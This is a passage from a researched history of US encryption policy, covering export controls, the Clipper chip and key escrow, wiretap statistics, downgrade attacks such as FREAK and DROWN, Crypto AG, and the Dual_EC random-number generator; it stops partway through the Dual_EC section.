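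A district court rejected Junger's challenge in 1998, holding that source code was too functional to count as protected expression. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* in April 2000. Its ruling was never withdrawn, but it was narrower than the one in *Bernstein*. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but accepted that national security might still justify regulating it. It left the lower court to decide whether Junger could challenge the new rules. Nobody had won a lasting judgment that encryption licensing was unconstitutional. Whether the court's reasoning about source code extends to AI model weights is a separate dispute.

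### The January 2000 rule

The lawsuits were one of several pressures on the government. Online commerce needed strong encryption, and open-source programmers were hard to police. Government agencies wanted to buy secure commercial software. A bill to loosen the controls had passed five committees of the House of Representatives. In September 1999, before the full House could vote, the administration announced that it would make similar changes itself. Diffie and Landau see this as a surrender that let the executive branch keep control of the rules.

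The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect on 14 January, let companies export encryption with keys of any length to non-government customers, except in the seven countries still under sanctions. Most products needed one technical review, but the company could start shipping if the bureau had not objected within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Widely sold "retail" products could also go to foreign governments, but other products still needed a licence for government customers. Anyone could post open-source encryption code online after emailing the bureau a copy or the web address.

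Export controls now depended on the kind of product and the customer rather than the strength of the encryption. Diffie and Landau consider this a clever compromise. Small businesses and ordinary users could get strong encryption, but equipment that protected large communications networks, the main targets of American interception, did not count as retail. Europe then loosened its own rules, and in October 2000 the United States dropped the 30-day wait and the distinction between government and private customers for exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

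### What the rules still require

The Commerce Department still controls encryption exports, through an agency now called the Bureau of Industry and Security. The State Department still licenses encryption designed for military use. Key length is now used mainly to set a minimum for the special rules, which generally apply to ordinary secret keys longer than 56 bits. Nearly every modern product exceeds that.

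Companies can classify many ordinary products themselves and export them without a licence, although some must send the government an annual report. More sensitive products, such as some network equipment and encryption components, need a government review first. Some sales to foreign governments still need a licence, and stricter rules cover exports to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. A March 2021 rule removed the requirement to notify the government about source code that anyone can download, unless the code uses non-standard cryptography, meaning proprietary or unpublished methods.

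## What the encryption export limits achieved and what they cost

US officials expected the export limits only to delay the spread of strong encryption, but critics usually held them to a harder standard. Wolfe, in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, called the limits futile because strong products were readily available overseas. They were, but an intelligence agency loses access only when people use strong encryption, and the evidence on use supports the government's case much better than the evidence on availability does.

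### Two counts of foreign products

The best-known evidence on foreign availability is from June 1999. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 hardware and software products from 35 countries outside the United States. The team, based partly at George Washington University, started from a database that Trusted Information Systems had begun in 1993, which listed 656 foreign products by the end of 1997. In three weeks, they found 149 more by asking for entries on mailing lists, going through trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searching the web. Since 656 and 149 add up to exactly 805, the total probably includes some products that had left the market by 1999.

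At least 167 of the products, about a fifth, used what the team called strong encryption, meaning any of five named ciphers that can use keys longer than 56 bits. This test was rough, because one of the five, Blowfish, also accepts keys as short as 32 bits. Many of the other products used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's 56-bit cipher, which was still far stronger than American export-grade encryption.

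Hoffman and colleagues inferred that foreign development was growing and spreading to new countries, and that foreign products were on average about as good as American ones. They did not estimate sales or user numbers. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that lobbied against the controls, paid for part of the research, and two of the authors worked for Network Associates, which sold encryption software. These ties are a reason to be careful with the inferences, though anyone could check the list of products.

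Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, repeated the survey when American and British officials were again asking for access to encrypted data. They found 865 products from 55 countries. Of these, 546 came from outside the United States, and 44% of the foreign products were free. The drop from 805 foreign products to 546 doesn't show a decline, since neither team claimed a complete list and the later team gathered its entries differently, starting with appeals on Schneier's blog. Very few products appear in both surveys.

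The 1999 survey can't show whether export limits reduced availability abroad, because it lists only existing products and nobody knows how many there would have been without the limits. There might have been more, or there might have been fewer, since the limits gave foreign companies a selling point. Schneier and colleagues nevertheless took the survey to show that the limits had done nothing to reduce availability. Their own survey supports the narrower conclusion that anyone who wants to avoid a weakened American product can easily find another. They concede that a compulsory weakness would still catch people who are too lazy to switch or unconcerned about surveillance. Such people mattered a great deal to the agencies in the 1990s, because the agencies relied on most of the world not bothering to encrypt.

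### What a product count leaves out

The National Research Council committee looked at an earlier version of the Trusted Information Systems list in 1996. The company had brochures for more than 800 products but had obtained fewer than 10% of the products themselves. Serious faults were apparent even from the brochures and manuals. A British product accepted one-character keys, and an Israeli product came with a vendor-supplied "super-password". The committee did not think that American security products were any better on average. It cited a magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography who had opened protected files from four of eight popular American programs in under two hours.

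More seriously, the count gives a specialist security program the same weight as a word processor. Someone abroad who wanted a separate encryption program had to find it, install it and persuade other people to do the same, whereas encryption built into a browser or an email program reaches people who never asked for it. In January 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA reported finding no general-purpose software with encryption from any manufacturer outside the United States. The committee explained the government's worry about PGP, a free program for encrypting email, by saying that two copies abroad were no plausible threat to national security but 20 million might be.

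By the end of the decade foreign companies had begun to meet the demand for stronger encryption, most clearly in online banking. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, entered the market by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Hoffman and colleagues quote a 1998 report by government advisers that credited Brokat with half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in a tenth of Brokat's revenue or less, so American companies were losing sales of banking software as well. Other firms sold products that strengthened the encryption in American software. One from Baltimore Technologies, a British-Irish company, sent traffic from 40-bit browsers through its own 128-bit program.

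### The case that the controls bought time

The Commerce Department defended the controls in public with little evidence. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) argued that the controls could be very effective because only a few countries had the technology to make sophisticated encryption, and those countries generally shared American security concerns. Its *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) acknowledged that the number of such countries was growing, but argued that the controls could still be very effective because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography. Neither report gave market shares or any evidence about what encryption the people under surveillance were using.

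The National Research Council committee made a better case for the controls' effect, concluding that they had slowed the use of encryption around the world. The committee had no obvious reason to overstate that effect, since it recommended loosening the controls. More than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, the controls had clearly reduced foreign sales of American products with encryption, and very few foreign vendors offered ordinary software with encryption.

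The committee added two qualifications. Major powers built their own ciphers, some of them unbreakable for practical purposes, and export rules could not prevent this. Most Americans used no encryption either, so people abroad might have ignored it even without the controls. But the United States is a poor comparison, because the export rules affected American products too. The FBI told the committee that the rules might well have slowed the spread of encryption products sold in the United States. The committee's best guess was that both the controls and public indifference kept use low.

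Even Diffie and Landau judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. That may give the policy too much credit, because few civilians wanted encryption for much of that time. They note that even after the rules changed, only a tiny fraction of the world's communications was cryptographically protected. They blame this partly on politics, but also on the difficulty of building encryption into communication systems and the large investment needed before anyone benefits.

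The controls therefore probably delayed the spread of strong encryption through ordinary products, though nobody has a good estimate of how long. Between the start of the 40-bit fast track and the January 2000 rule, the web browser went from a curiosity to a standard part of personal computers, so a delay in that period affected what many people used. Microsoft, for example, prepared to ship Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the committee expected that many would not.

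The National Research Council committee recommended relaxing the controls without abolishing them, partly to "buy time" for the agencies to adjust. It also thought the 40-bit limit could be strict enough to work against the agencies. Foreign customers who refused 40-bit products might accept 56-bit ones, and the committee preferred that to their buying foreign products with even longer keys. American vendors also had to show the government how their exported products worked, while foreign vendors did not. The public record shows that the controls caused a delay, but the delay's value can't be judged from that record because what the agencies did with the extra years is secret.

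### How quickly the permitted keys weakened

While the agencies gained time, the encryption that people were allowed to buy got easier to break. Programmers and activists demonstrated this by searching for keys in public:

| Date | Key length | Who searched, and with what | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40 bits | Damien Doligez in France, with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
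| January 1996 | 40 bits | A student at MIT, with one graphics computer costing $83,000 | 8 days |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, with about 250 workstations | 3.5 hours |
| June 1997 | 56 bits | Volunteers on the internet, with thousands of ordinary computers | 96 days |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | The EFF, with a purpose-built machine costing under $250,000 | 56 hours |
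| January 1999 | 56 bits | The EFF's machine and nearly 100,000 volunteers' computers | 22 hours |

The times depend partly on luck, because a search stops when it reaches the right key. Doligez searched slightly more than half of the possible keys. The MIT student's computer tested about 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try every 40-bit key and about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key. Seventeen months later, volunteers found a 56-bit key by sharing the work.

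An attacker could have spent far less than $83,000. Blaze and colleagues estimated in January 1996 that a programmable chip costing about $400 could find a 40-bit key in five hours on average. They recommended keys of at least 75 bits for immediate use, and about 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for the next 20 years.

The rules changed more slowly than the computers. The general 40-bit limit stayed in place for more than three years after Doligez's search. The government published the rule freeing 56-bit exports on 31 December 1998, and the 22-hour search came less than three weeks later. A foreign intelligence service could presumably have done the same earlier, without announcing it, against businesses that American companies were supplying with 40-bit products.

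### Wiretaps

Officials also defended the controls as a way to keep encryption from criminals and terrorists. The best public evidence on criminals is the annual count of wiretaps that American judges authorize. It has covered encryption only since 2000, so it shows what happened after the controls ended but not while they were in force.

For years, encryption rarely stopped police wiretaps. According to *Government wiretaps foiled by encryption for the first time*, a 2013 news story, investigators met encryption in 109 cases between 2000 and 2011 and got past it every time. In 2012 it defeated them in four. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) reports that 11 of 4,148 wiretaps in 2015, about a quarter of one percent, could not be deciphered. Strong encryption had by then been free to download for more than 20 years. Criminals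 did not adopt it as soon as they could get it, as had been assumed, and it did not quickly cut off police access to communications, as early warnings had predicted.

Amy Hess of the FBI thought the official counts were misleading. She said agents don't pursue a wiretap when they expect the suspect to use an encrypted device, according to The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015). That is plausible, and it would make the counts too low by an unknown amount. The counts also leave out wiretaps under foreign intelligence laws, which are closer to the purpose of the export controls.

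The latest figures look very different. Judges authorized 1,735 wiretaps in 2025, according to the U.S. Courts. Investigators encountered encryption in 525 of them, or 30%, and could not read the messages in 486 of those. For 2024, the U.S. Courts had reported 608 wiretaps with encryption, including 533 in which investigators could not read the messages. The number of wiretaps with encryption fell in 2025 only because there were fewer wiretaps. Federal judges authorized 32% fewer than in 2024, while federal wiretaps with encryption fell by 15%.

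The change since 2015 most likely happened because popular messaging services made strong encryption the default. WhatsApp, for instance, finished turning it on for all its users in 2016. Criminals no longer had to choose a special program, because the one they already used was encrypted. The export controls had postponed this kind of default encryption in the 1990s, and the long quiet period in the wiretap figures suggests that defaults mattered more than availability. The figures don't measure how many investigations failed, since police who can't read a suspect's messages may still have location records, informants or the phone itself.

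### Lost sales

American companies said the controls were costing them a fortune. The estimates that the National Research Council committee collected were far apart:

- The Software Publishers Association cited a survey that found $160 million in known losses in 1993.
- The Business Software Alliance put the revenue "at risk" in the same year at $6 billion to $9 billion.
- The Computer Systems Policy Project expected annual exposure in 2000 of $3 billion to $6 billion for encryption products, plus $30 billion to $60 billion for the computer systems sold with them.

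All three were trade groups whose members wanted looser rules. Only the lowest figure was an estimate of losses. The others measured sales that the controls might affect, including some that would have gone ahead anyway.

The sales that American vendors lost because of the export limits were hard to estimate. If a foreign company rejects an office software package because its encryption is weak, the vendor loses the sale of the whole package, not just the small part that is encryption. The company might also have preferred a cheaper rival, and it rarely explains its choice. Some customers never asked American vendors for a bid. The committee could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It accepted a few hundred million dollars a year as a reasonable minimum and expected that figure to grow.

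Counting licence refusals gives a much smaller figure, but it is no more reliable. In fiscal year 1999, officials refused 20 of 1,749 applications. The refused exports were worth about $13 million, compared with $3.7 billion for the approved ones. But companies told the committee that they didn't apply when early conversations with officials went badly. Some also kept their complaints private because they feared that speaking out would hurt their next application.

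The export limits were harder on small companies than on large ones, which had lawyers who understood the rules. Small companies were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether. The limits also hurt users. Intruders copied paper documents and computer files at one multinational's customer support office in China. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the exception for American-controlled firms did not apply because a Chinese company owned the site. When a US bank wanted encryption for its branch in China, the State Department held up the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract. The bank still got its encryption, and the delay presumably did nothing for human rights.

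The United States did not lose its lead in software, which had been the worst commercial fear. Schneier and colleagues found in 2016 that it still produced more encryption products than any other country, including the most widely used ones. Because the government had dropped most of the limits by then, this shows only that the industry recovered or was never badly hurt. It might still have lost its lead if the limits had stayed in place.

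### Weak encryption that outlived the rules

In 2015 and 2016, researchers found three ways to exploit encryption methods left over from the export limits. When a browser opens a secure connection, it and the website's server first choose an encryption method that both support. In the 1990s, developers added export-grade methods to the list so that American servers could connect to browsers sold abroad. Nobody needed these methods after 2000, but many server operators never switched them off.

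The first, FREAK, became public in March 2015. An attacker who controlled part of the network, such as a public Wi-Fi point, altered the browser's opening message to request an export-grade key. The server sent a 512-bit public key, the longest that the 1992 rules had allowed, and several major browsers accepted it because of a bug. The attacker could work out the matching private key in about seven hours, using roughly $100 of rented computing. Many servers kept the same weak key for long periods, so an attacker could break many connections with one calculation. More than a third of websites with certificates that browsers trusted were vulnerable, including the NSA's own public site.

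Logjam followed in May. It was a similar attack on another public-key method, Diffie-Hellman, but it exploited a flaw in the connection protocol itself, so it could work even against a correctly written browser. About 8.4% of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of preparatory calculation on that number, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute.

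DROWN, an attack published in March 2016, worked even when the victim's browser supported only modern encryption. An attacker recorded a strongly encrypted connection, then sent many specially made requests to a server that still accepted SSLv2, a web encryption protocol from 1995. The attacker could then break the 40-bit keys in the replies to recover the secret protecting the recorded connection. The researchers did this in under eight hours for $440. A company with an up-to-date web server could still be exposed if an old mail server used the same private key. The researchers estimated that a third of all servers offering secure web connections were vulnerable.

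The researchers measured how many sites were vulnerable, but there is no public evidence that criminals used any of these attacks on a large scale. Still, the weak modes exposed people whose own software supported much stronger encryption, many of them Americans whom the export rules had never covered. Browser makers and server operators responded by removing the weak modes, which they could have done at any time since January 2000.

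## The Clipper chip and key escrow

The export limits kept messages readable to the government by keeping encryption weak, so other people could read them too. On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a different approach for telephones. The Clipper chip would encrypt calls with a cipher much stronger than the usual commercial ones, and the government would hold a copy of every chip's key. The National Research Council committee described this kind of key escrow as an attempt to reconcile information security with the needs of law enforcement and, to a lesser extent, national security.

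### The bargain

The government designed Clipper in response to one product, the TSD-3600, which AT&T announced in 1992. The box fitted between a telephone's handset and its base and used DES to encrypt calls to anyone with the same box. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Matt Blaze, then a new researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the NSA quickly designed a replacement with government access, and that officials persuaded AT&T to use it and recall the DES models.

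In return, the government agreed to buy many of the new devices. Sessions (1993), then director of the FBI, told the National Security Council that AT&T would make 9,000 for the government at about $1,000 each. The money would probably come from a Justice Department fund of forfeited assets.

Clipper would give other manufacturers access to foreign customers. Companies could rarely export strong encryption in ordinary products, but they could sell Clipper products to most buyers abroad after an initial review, according to Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid in *Key Escrowing Today*. Smid managed the escrow programme, and Denning had reviewed Clipper's secret cipher for the government. Officials also hoped that the government's own purchases would make Clipper the standard for everyone else (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, *Doomed to Repeat History?*, 2015).

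The NSA designed the cipher, called Skipjack. Its 80-bit key had 2^24, or about 17 million, times as many possible values as a DES key. The outside reviewers estimated that 36 years would pass before searching for a Skipjack key cost as little as searching for a DES key did in 1993. This figure follows if the cost of computing halves every 18 months, since each halving cancels out one of the 24 extra bits.

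The NSA kept Skipjack secret mainly to protect the government's access. Anyone who knew how the cipher worked could have built a compatible device without the escrow feature, so the NSA allowed Skipjack only inside tamper-resistant chips.

In February 1994 the government adopted the design as a voluntary standard for its own agencies. *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), from the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced the decision. A study of one version of the chip was under way, and NIST gave estimates that a specialist laboratory would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to reverse engineer it.

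### One call, step by step

Three kinds of key were involved, each 80 bits long. The session key encrypted a single call. The unit key was unique to one chip and never encrypted a conversation itself. All compatible chips shared the family key. A call worked like this:

1. The caller pressed a button, and the two devices agreed on a new session key using a public-key method. Each device displayed four characters derived from the key, which the callers could read aloud to check that nobody was intercepting the exchange.
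2. Each chip encrypted the session key with its own unit key, added its serial number and a checksum, and encrypted the whole package with the family key. The result was the 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field.
3. The devices exchanged their access fields. A chip would not decrypt the call until it had received a field that passed its check.
4. The conversation went ahead, encrypted with the session key.

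The access field had three parts:

| Part | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | 32 bits | Told investigators which unit key to ask for |
| Session key, encrypted with the unit key | 80 bits | Let them decrypt the call once they had the unit key |
| Checksum | 16 bits | Let the receiving chip detect a false field |

Investigators first needed legal authority for a wiretap, normally a court order. The phone company then sent the suspect's calls to a monitoring site, where a special computer used the family key to decrypt the access field and read the serial number. The investigators sent that number to two escrow agents, NIST and a division of the Treasury Department, and certified that the wiretap was lawful. A government lawyer also had to confirm this.

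Each escrow agency held one share of the unit key. Officers from both agencies carried their shares on floppy disks to the monitoring site, where a computer compared them bit by bit, writing 1 where they differed and 0 where they matched. Shares beginning 1010 and 0110, for example, gave a key beginning 1100. One share alone left every possible key equally likely, so a thief would have needed to steal both. The unit key then decrypted the session key, which decrypted both sides of the conversation.

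The investigators had to erase the unit key when their authority ran out. Until they did, they could decrypt any call made with that device, including old calls they had recorded. One company commenting on the standard objected that a leaked unit key would expose everything the device had ever encrypted or would encrypt. NIST replied that administrative procedures would control the use of keys, and that later chips could include a technical limit. When Denning and Smid described the system in mid-1994, the escrow agents had not yet released any keys for a real wiretap.

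### Blaze's false access field

The access field's layout created a weakness. A receiving chip did not have the sending chip's unit key, so it could test only the checksum and could not verify that the encrypted session key in the field was genuine.

Blaze discovered how little protection this gave by experimenting with a prototype email encryption card that the NSA had lent for research. The card's chip had the same escrow functions as Clipper, and a computer could query it directly. The simplest tricks failed because the card rejected a field with even one bit changed, as well as one left over from an earlier session key.

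But a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values. The chip would decrypt a random 128-bit field into a random serial number, encrypted key and checksum, and the checksum would be right about once in 65,536 tries. Someone could therefore keep submitting random fields to their own card until it accepted one, then send that field with the message. The recipient's unmodified device would accept it too, but investigators who decrypted it would find only meaningless data.

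The search would succeed about half the time within 45,000 tries, and would take 65,536 tries on average. Denning and Smid put the average at 42 minutes, or about 38 milliseconds a try. At that speed, getting past a 32-bit checksum would have taken about five years, but the field had no room for one because its three parts already filled all 128 bits.

The *New York Times* reported the flaw on its front page, and the government responded on 2 June 1994. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* pointed out that the method did not help anyone read another person's messages. It was also too slow for phone calls, with a delay of 28 minutes according to Blaze's draft. NIST wrote that government researchers had known users could defeat the access feature and had accepted this because defeating it would take substantial time and trouble.

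This was a good answer for telephones. Denning and Smid added that AT&T's device gave users no way to test false fields, and that it cut off if a valid field did not arrive quickly. They also expected production versions of the email card to count faulty fields and lock up after too many. On a phone call, both chips sent an access field for the same session key, so if one party's field was false, investigators could in principle have used the other's.

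The answer was weaker for email, because a sender could find a false field before sending the message and a half-hour delay might not matter. The chip was supposed to make government access a condition of using Skipjack, but a 16-bit check could not guarantee that.

### Why most evaders would not need the flaw

NIST also argued that people trying to avoid government access would choose something simpler than Blaze's method. They could use a device without escrow, or encrypt their messages with a second device before the Clipper chip did. This argument made Blaze's method look unimportant, but it was also the strongest objection to the whole scheme, because the standard was voluntary and people with something to hide could avoid it.

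During the consultation on the standard, one industry organisation and 20 individuals had already written that people engaged in illegal activities were unlikely to use it. NIST replied only that the administration had chosen to encourage widespread use of escrow devices to make strong encryption broadly available and affordable.

NIST could have made a better argument for that reply. If ordinary telephones had come with Clipper, careless criminals would have used it without thinking. The later wiretap figures make this plausible, because for years few suspects used strong encryption even though they could download it free. In terms of the formula for harm prevented, nearly all determined evaders would have switched to a substitute at least as good for them, so escrow could catch only the people who used whatever came with their phone, and it depended on Clipper becoming common.

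The government could have tried to ban the alternatives to Clipper. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* quotes a classified 1992 report in which the FBI argued for prohibiting encryption that police could not decrypt in real time. Critics of Clipper expected such a ban to follow, and 200 individuals and five industry organisations asked for guarantees that it would not. NIST answered that the administration had promised not to propose new limits on encryption. The National Research Council committee later advised against any ban on unescrowed encryption, partly because people would have many technical ways around it and because it would raise constitutional problems.

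That left persuading the public, which was hard. NIST received 320 comments on the proposed standard, and Kehl and colleagues report that only two were positive. The comments were not a representative sample, since the EFF had collected and forwarded 225 of them. But in a CNN/Time poll in March 1994, 80% of Americans opposed the chip.

### Few buyers

AT&T was the only company that ever made a full product with the chip, a telephone device that, according to Blaze, sold for more than $1,000. Blaze writes in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, the notes to a photograph of one, that the government was the only major customer and that most of its units sat unopened in storage for over ten years. AT&T eventually sold the division that made the device.

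Escrow was only part of the reason secure telephones were expensive. A programmed Clipper chip cost $26, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*, and Sessions had expected the government to pay about $1,000 per device whether it contained Clipper or DES. Both people on a call also needed a secure telephone. The chip was a bigger disadvantage in computers, where software could encrypt data at almost no extra cost.

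AT&T's customers could also avoid escrow by choosing a different AT&T model from the same range. Blaze lists two that had no Clipper chip, one with a weak 40-bit cipher for export and one with a 56-bit cipher. A later model contained the chip but switched to one of these unescrowed ciphers when it called a device that used them.

The escrow system had been planned for much greater use. NIST estimated that it would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. If the only devices in use had been the 9,000 that the government planned to buy, the system would have cost nearly $1,800 per device a year to run. Much of the work was manual at first. Officers from both escrow agents had to be in the secure room while a machine programmed the chips, at about 120 an hour, and if one officer stepped out, everyone had to leave.

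### Escrow in software

Clipper was a chip because people can easily change software. A user could remove the part of a program that sent the access field. NIST acknowledged in 1994 that secure software versions had been hard to devise, and invited companies to help. Software companies had little interest in putting a special chip in every computer, so the government's next proposals dropped the chip.

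Under the plan that followed Clipper, companies could use a cipher of their choice with keys of up to 64 bits if government-certified private escrow agents held the keys. Companies that agreed would get looser export controls. Critics called this plan and its successor Clipper II and Clipper III. The government proposed another version in July 1996, now calling it "key recovery". Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, told Jarvis and Martin that officials marketed it as something everyone would want, because people lose their keys.

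A company might well want a spare key to its own files, but it had much less reason to want one for a phone call that had ended. In October, the government offered to let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery, and eleven companies formed an alliance to work on it. The alliance grew to more than fifty members, which the vice president's office took as a sign that the plan had enough support.

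It is unclear how many members meant to deliver. Jim Bidzos ran RSA Data Security, one of the eleven founding companies, yet wrote in the *New York Times* in September 1997 that key recovery was like giving the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives. He later said that some members had wanted to help, while others had only wanted to avoid refusing the government outright.

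By then, almost a dozen specialists, including Blaze, Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, had published a report on the risks of key recovery. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group partly funded by industry, had brought them together. They examined the government's requirements for all recovery systems rather than a particular product. They concluded that systems with key recovery were inherently less secure, more expensive and harder to use than similar systems without it, and that building them on the scale the government wanted would be enormously complex and far beyond the field's experience.

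Clipper's operators had to protect every unit key for years against thieves and dishonest insiders, yet be ready to hand one over quickly enough to meet the design goal of letting investigators decrypt calls within two hours of presenting a valid certification. Clipper had two escrow agents and one kind of chip, while a general recovery system would have had to do the same job across many companies' products and a large number of private key holders.

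The US government also needed other countries to cooperate, since foreign customers were unlikely to want a product whose keys were available only to US officials. France supported the American proposals at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed them. Britain backed away after its government changed in 1997. That year the OECD declined to endorse key escrow, and in October the European Commission rejected it.

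Jarvis and Martin date the end of the policy to around this time, although the export rules continued to favour recoverable products until January 2000, when broader changes the government had announced in September 1999 took effect. The NSA published Skipjack in June 1998. By then, little key escrow remained for the algorithm's secrecy to protect.

### Why the policy collapsed

Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" to Clipper. The timing fits reasonably well for the chip, but the wider escrow policy lasted about three more years in software that did not use the flawed checksum. Even for the chip, the flaw probably mattered more as an embarrassment than as a practical way to evade a wiretap. Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened Clipper's end, but that escrow would have failed anyway because it put everyone's keys in one attractive target and made cheap encryption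 expensive.

Crypto Museum credits the end of key escrow to free encryption programs such as PGP, which the government could not have stopped people using. To compare this explanation with others, Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people in early 2021 who had taken part in the dispute, including former officials, executives and campaigners. Most of those who discussed PGP thought it had done little to end escrow, because it was too hard for ordinary people to use. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, said the agency would gladly have accepted a world in which only companies making less than $10 million a year wrote encryption programs, because it expected small firms to make mistakes it could exploit. It was far more worried about strong encryption in large companies' products.

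The interviewees disagreed about whether court rulings led the government to drop escrow. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, thought the rulings against the export rules had been the main reason, along with public anger over privacy. McConnell, who was closer to the decision, said the papers sent to senior officials and the President never treated those cases as relevant to escrow. The cases were also still unresolved in late 1997.

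A 2003 study by Pednekar-Magal and Shields suggested that the White House gave way because Congress would otherwise have passed a bill to free encryption from controls. Jarvis and Martin found little support for this in their interviews. Congress was deadlocked for most of the 1990s, and none of the main encryption bills on either side became law.

The deciding factor seems to have been industry's argument that escrow would shut American companies out of foreign markets. McConnell called industry the strongest voice and the biggest factor. Denning, who had defended Clipper in public, also thought industry had perhaps mattered most, and added that the FBI hadn't been having much trouble with encryption. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, said everyone understood that escrow could not work if the companies did not want it to. He also thought it was better for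 foreigners to buy an American product the government knew about than an Israeli or Russian one it did not.

Eleven people's memories after more than 20 years are limited evidence, particularly since only about a fifth of those approached took part. Still, former officials who had worked on the policy gave much the same account as the companies' supporters. This explanation also incorporates some of the others. Industry's argument was persuasive because foreign companies could supply encryption without escrow, and it became more persuasive when allied governments refused to adopt escrow.

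Baker said that nobody had looked very closely at whether the argument was correct. A company might, for example, have kept its Turkish customers' keys in Turkey, where only Turkish courts could order their release. No company wanted to try this, and the NSA could not credibly insist that such a product would sell because, as Baker noted, nobody relies on the agency for market studies.

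## Where built-in government access worked and what it exposed

Clipper failed largely because customers had alternatives. Other systems with government access kept their users for years or decades, although outsiders took over some of that access. The reason users stayed matters in each case.

### Wiretaps in the phone network

In October 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, or CALEA. It requires American telephone carriers to build networks that let them isolate one customer's calls and deliver them to investigators who have legal authority, usually a court order. Congress authorised $500 million to help pay for changes to older equipment. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the requirement to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect with ordinary telephones.

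CALEA gave the government built-in access, which Clipper could not, because a few licensed companies ran the networks and all of them had to provide it, so a suspect gained nothing by changing carriers. But a carrier has to decrypt a call only if it supplied the encryption and can undo it. That large gap mattered little until messaging apps, which CALEA does not cover, turned on strong encryption for everyone.

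Intruders have also used built-in access. In 2004 someone planted hidden software in the Ericsson switches of Vodafone's Greek mobile network. The switches came with wiretapping functions, but Vodafone had not bought the separate program for managing wiretaps, so it had no log of their use. The intruders ran the functions directly and copied the conversations of about 100 people, including the prime minister, to prepaid phones. A fault in the intruders' software then stopped some text messages from arriving, which led Ericsson to investigate, and the tapping ended in March 2005. No court has established who did it.

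Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies. In November 2024 the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the hackers had taken customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a few people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. A foreign intelligence service with a list of wiretap targets would learn which of its agents the FBI had noticed.

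Athens is stronger evidence against built-in access than Salt Typhoon, because the intruders in Athens used the wiretapping functions. Salt Typhoon relied heavily on known flaws in network equipment and could probably have stolen call records from networks with no wiretap system. Even so, American officials responded to it by advising people at high risk to use end-to-end encrypted apps, in which only the sender and recipient hold the keys, although the FBI had complained about such encryption for years.

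### Crypto AG's secret owners

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought it. The NSA helped design ciphers that looked sound to customers but that the agencies could break. The *Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the arrangement in February 2020, drawing on internal intelligence histories. According to the *Post*, roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded in the 1980s came from Crypto's machines.

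Crypto's customers had plenty of alternatives, including building their own machines. They stayed because they did not know about the built-in access, and because a specialist firm in a neutral country seemed safer than an American or Soviet one. The Soviet Union and China never trusted Crypto enough to buy from it, so the scheme missed the two most important targets.

Suspicion alone did little damage to Crypto's business. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months. After his release, Bühler spoke publicly about the company, and several governments cancelled or suspended contracts. According to the CIA's history, however, Iran resumed buying almost immediately. Replacing a whole diplomatic service's equipment is expensive, and the customers had no proof of their suspicions.

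### Dual_EC and the Juniper firewalls

Secret keys have to be unpredictable, so encryption software needs a good source of random numbers. In 2006 NIST approved four methods for generating them. One of these, Dual_EC, came from the NSA and was much slower than the others.

Dual_EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure in which anyone can multiply a point by a whole number but nobody can feasibly work backwards to find the number. The generator keeps a secret number s and repeats two steps:

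1. It calculates sQ and outputs the point's x-coordinate, without the first 16 bits.
2. It calculates sP and uses that point's x-coordinate as the next secret.

Whoever chose the points could have picked them so that P = dQ and kept d. That person could take one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and recover sQ. Multiplying by d gives dsQ = sP, which reveals the next secret and makes every later output predictable. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in August 2007.

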